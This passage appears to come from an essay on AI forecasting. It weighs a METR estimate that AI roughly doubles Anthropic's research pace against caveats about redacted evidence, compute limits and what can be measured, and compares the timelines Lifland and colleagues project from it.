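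Lifland and colleagues relied on a METR report on Anthropic more than on any other source. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7, close to $2^{0.8}\approx1.74$. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

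The group then projected the trend in several ways. One method extended recent gains in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, and gave a date between July and September 2027. Another used Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI helped them and gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027.

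This is better evidence for Greenblatt's reply than any theorem, because it concerns the speed of AI research. At 1.7 times the usual pace, a six-year lag would shrink to about three and a half years. But the evidence comes largely from one report on one company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Several of the projections also start from the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is less impressive.

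The forecast for white-collar work needs a further step. Wiblin noted in July that writing code is only part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what the companies' staff do as AI takes it over. A shortage of computer chips for experiments could also limit progress, however many AI researchers a company had. Even if research sped up, AI might first improve at whatever the researchers could measure, and they still had no good measure of how well AI runs a café.
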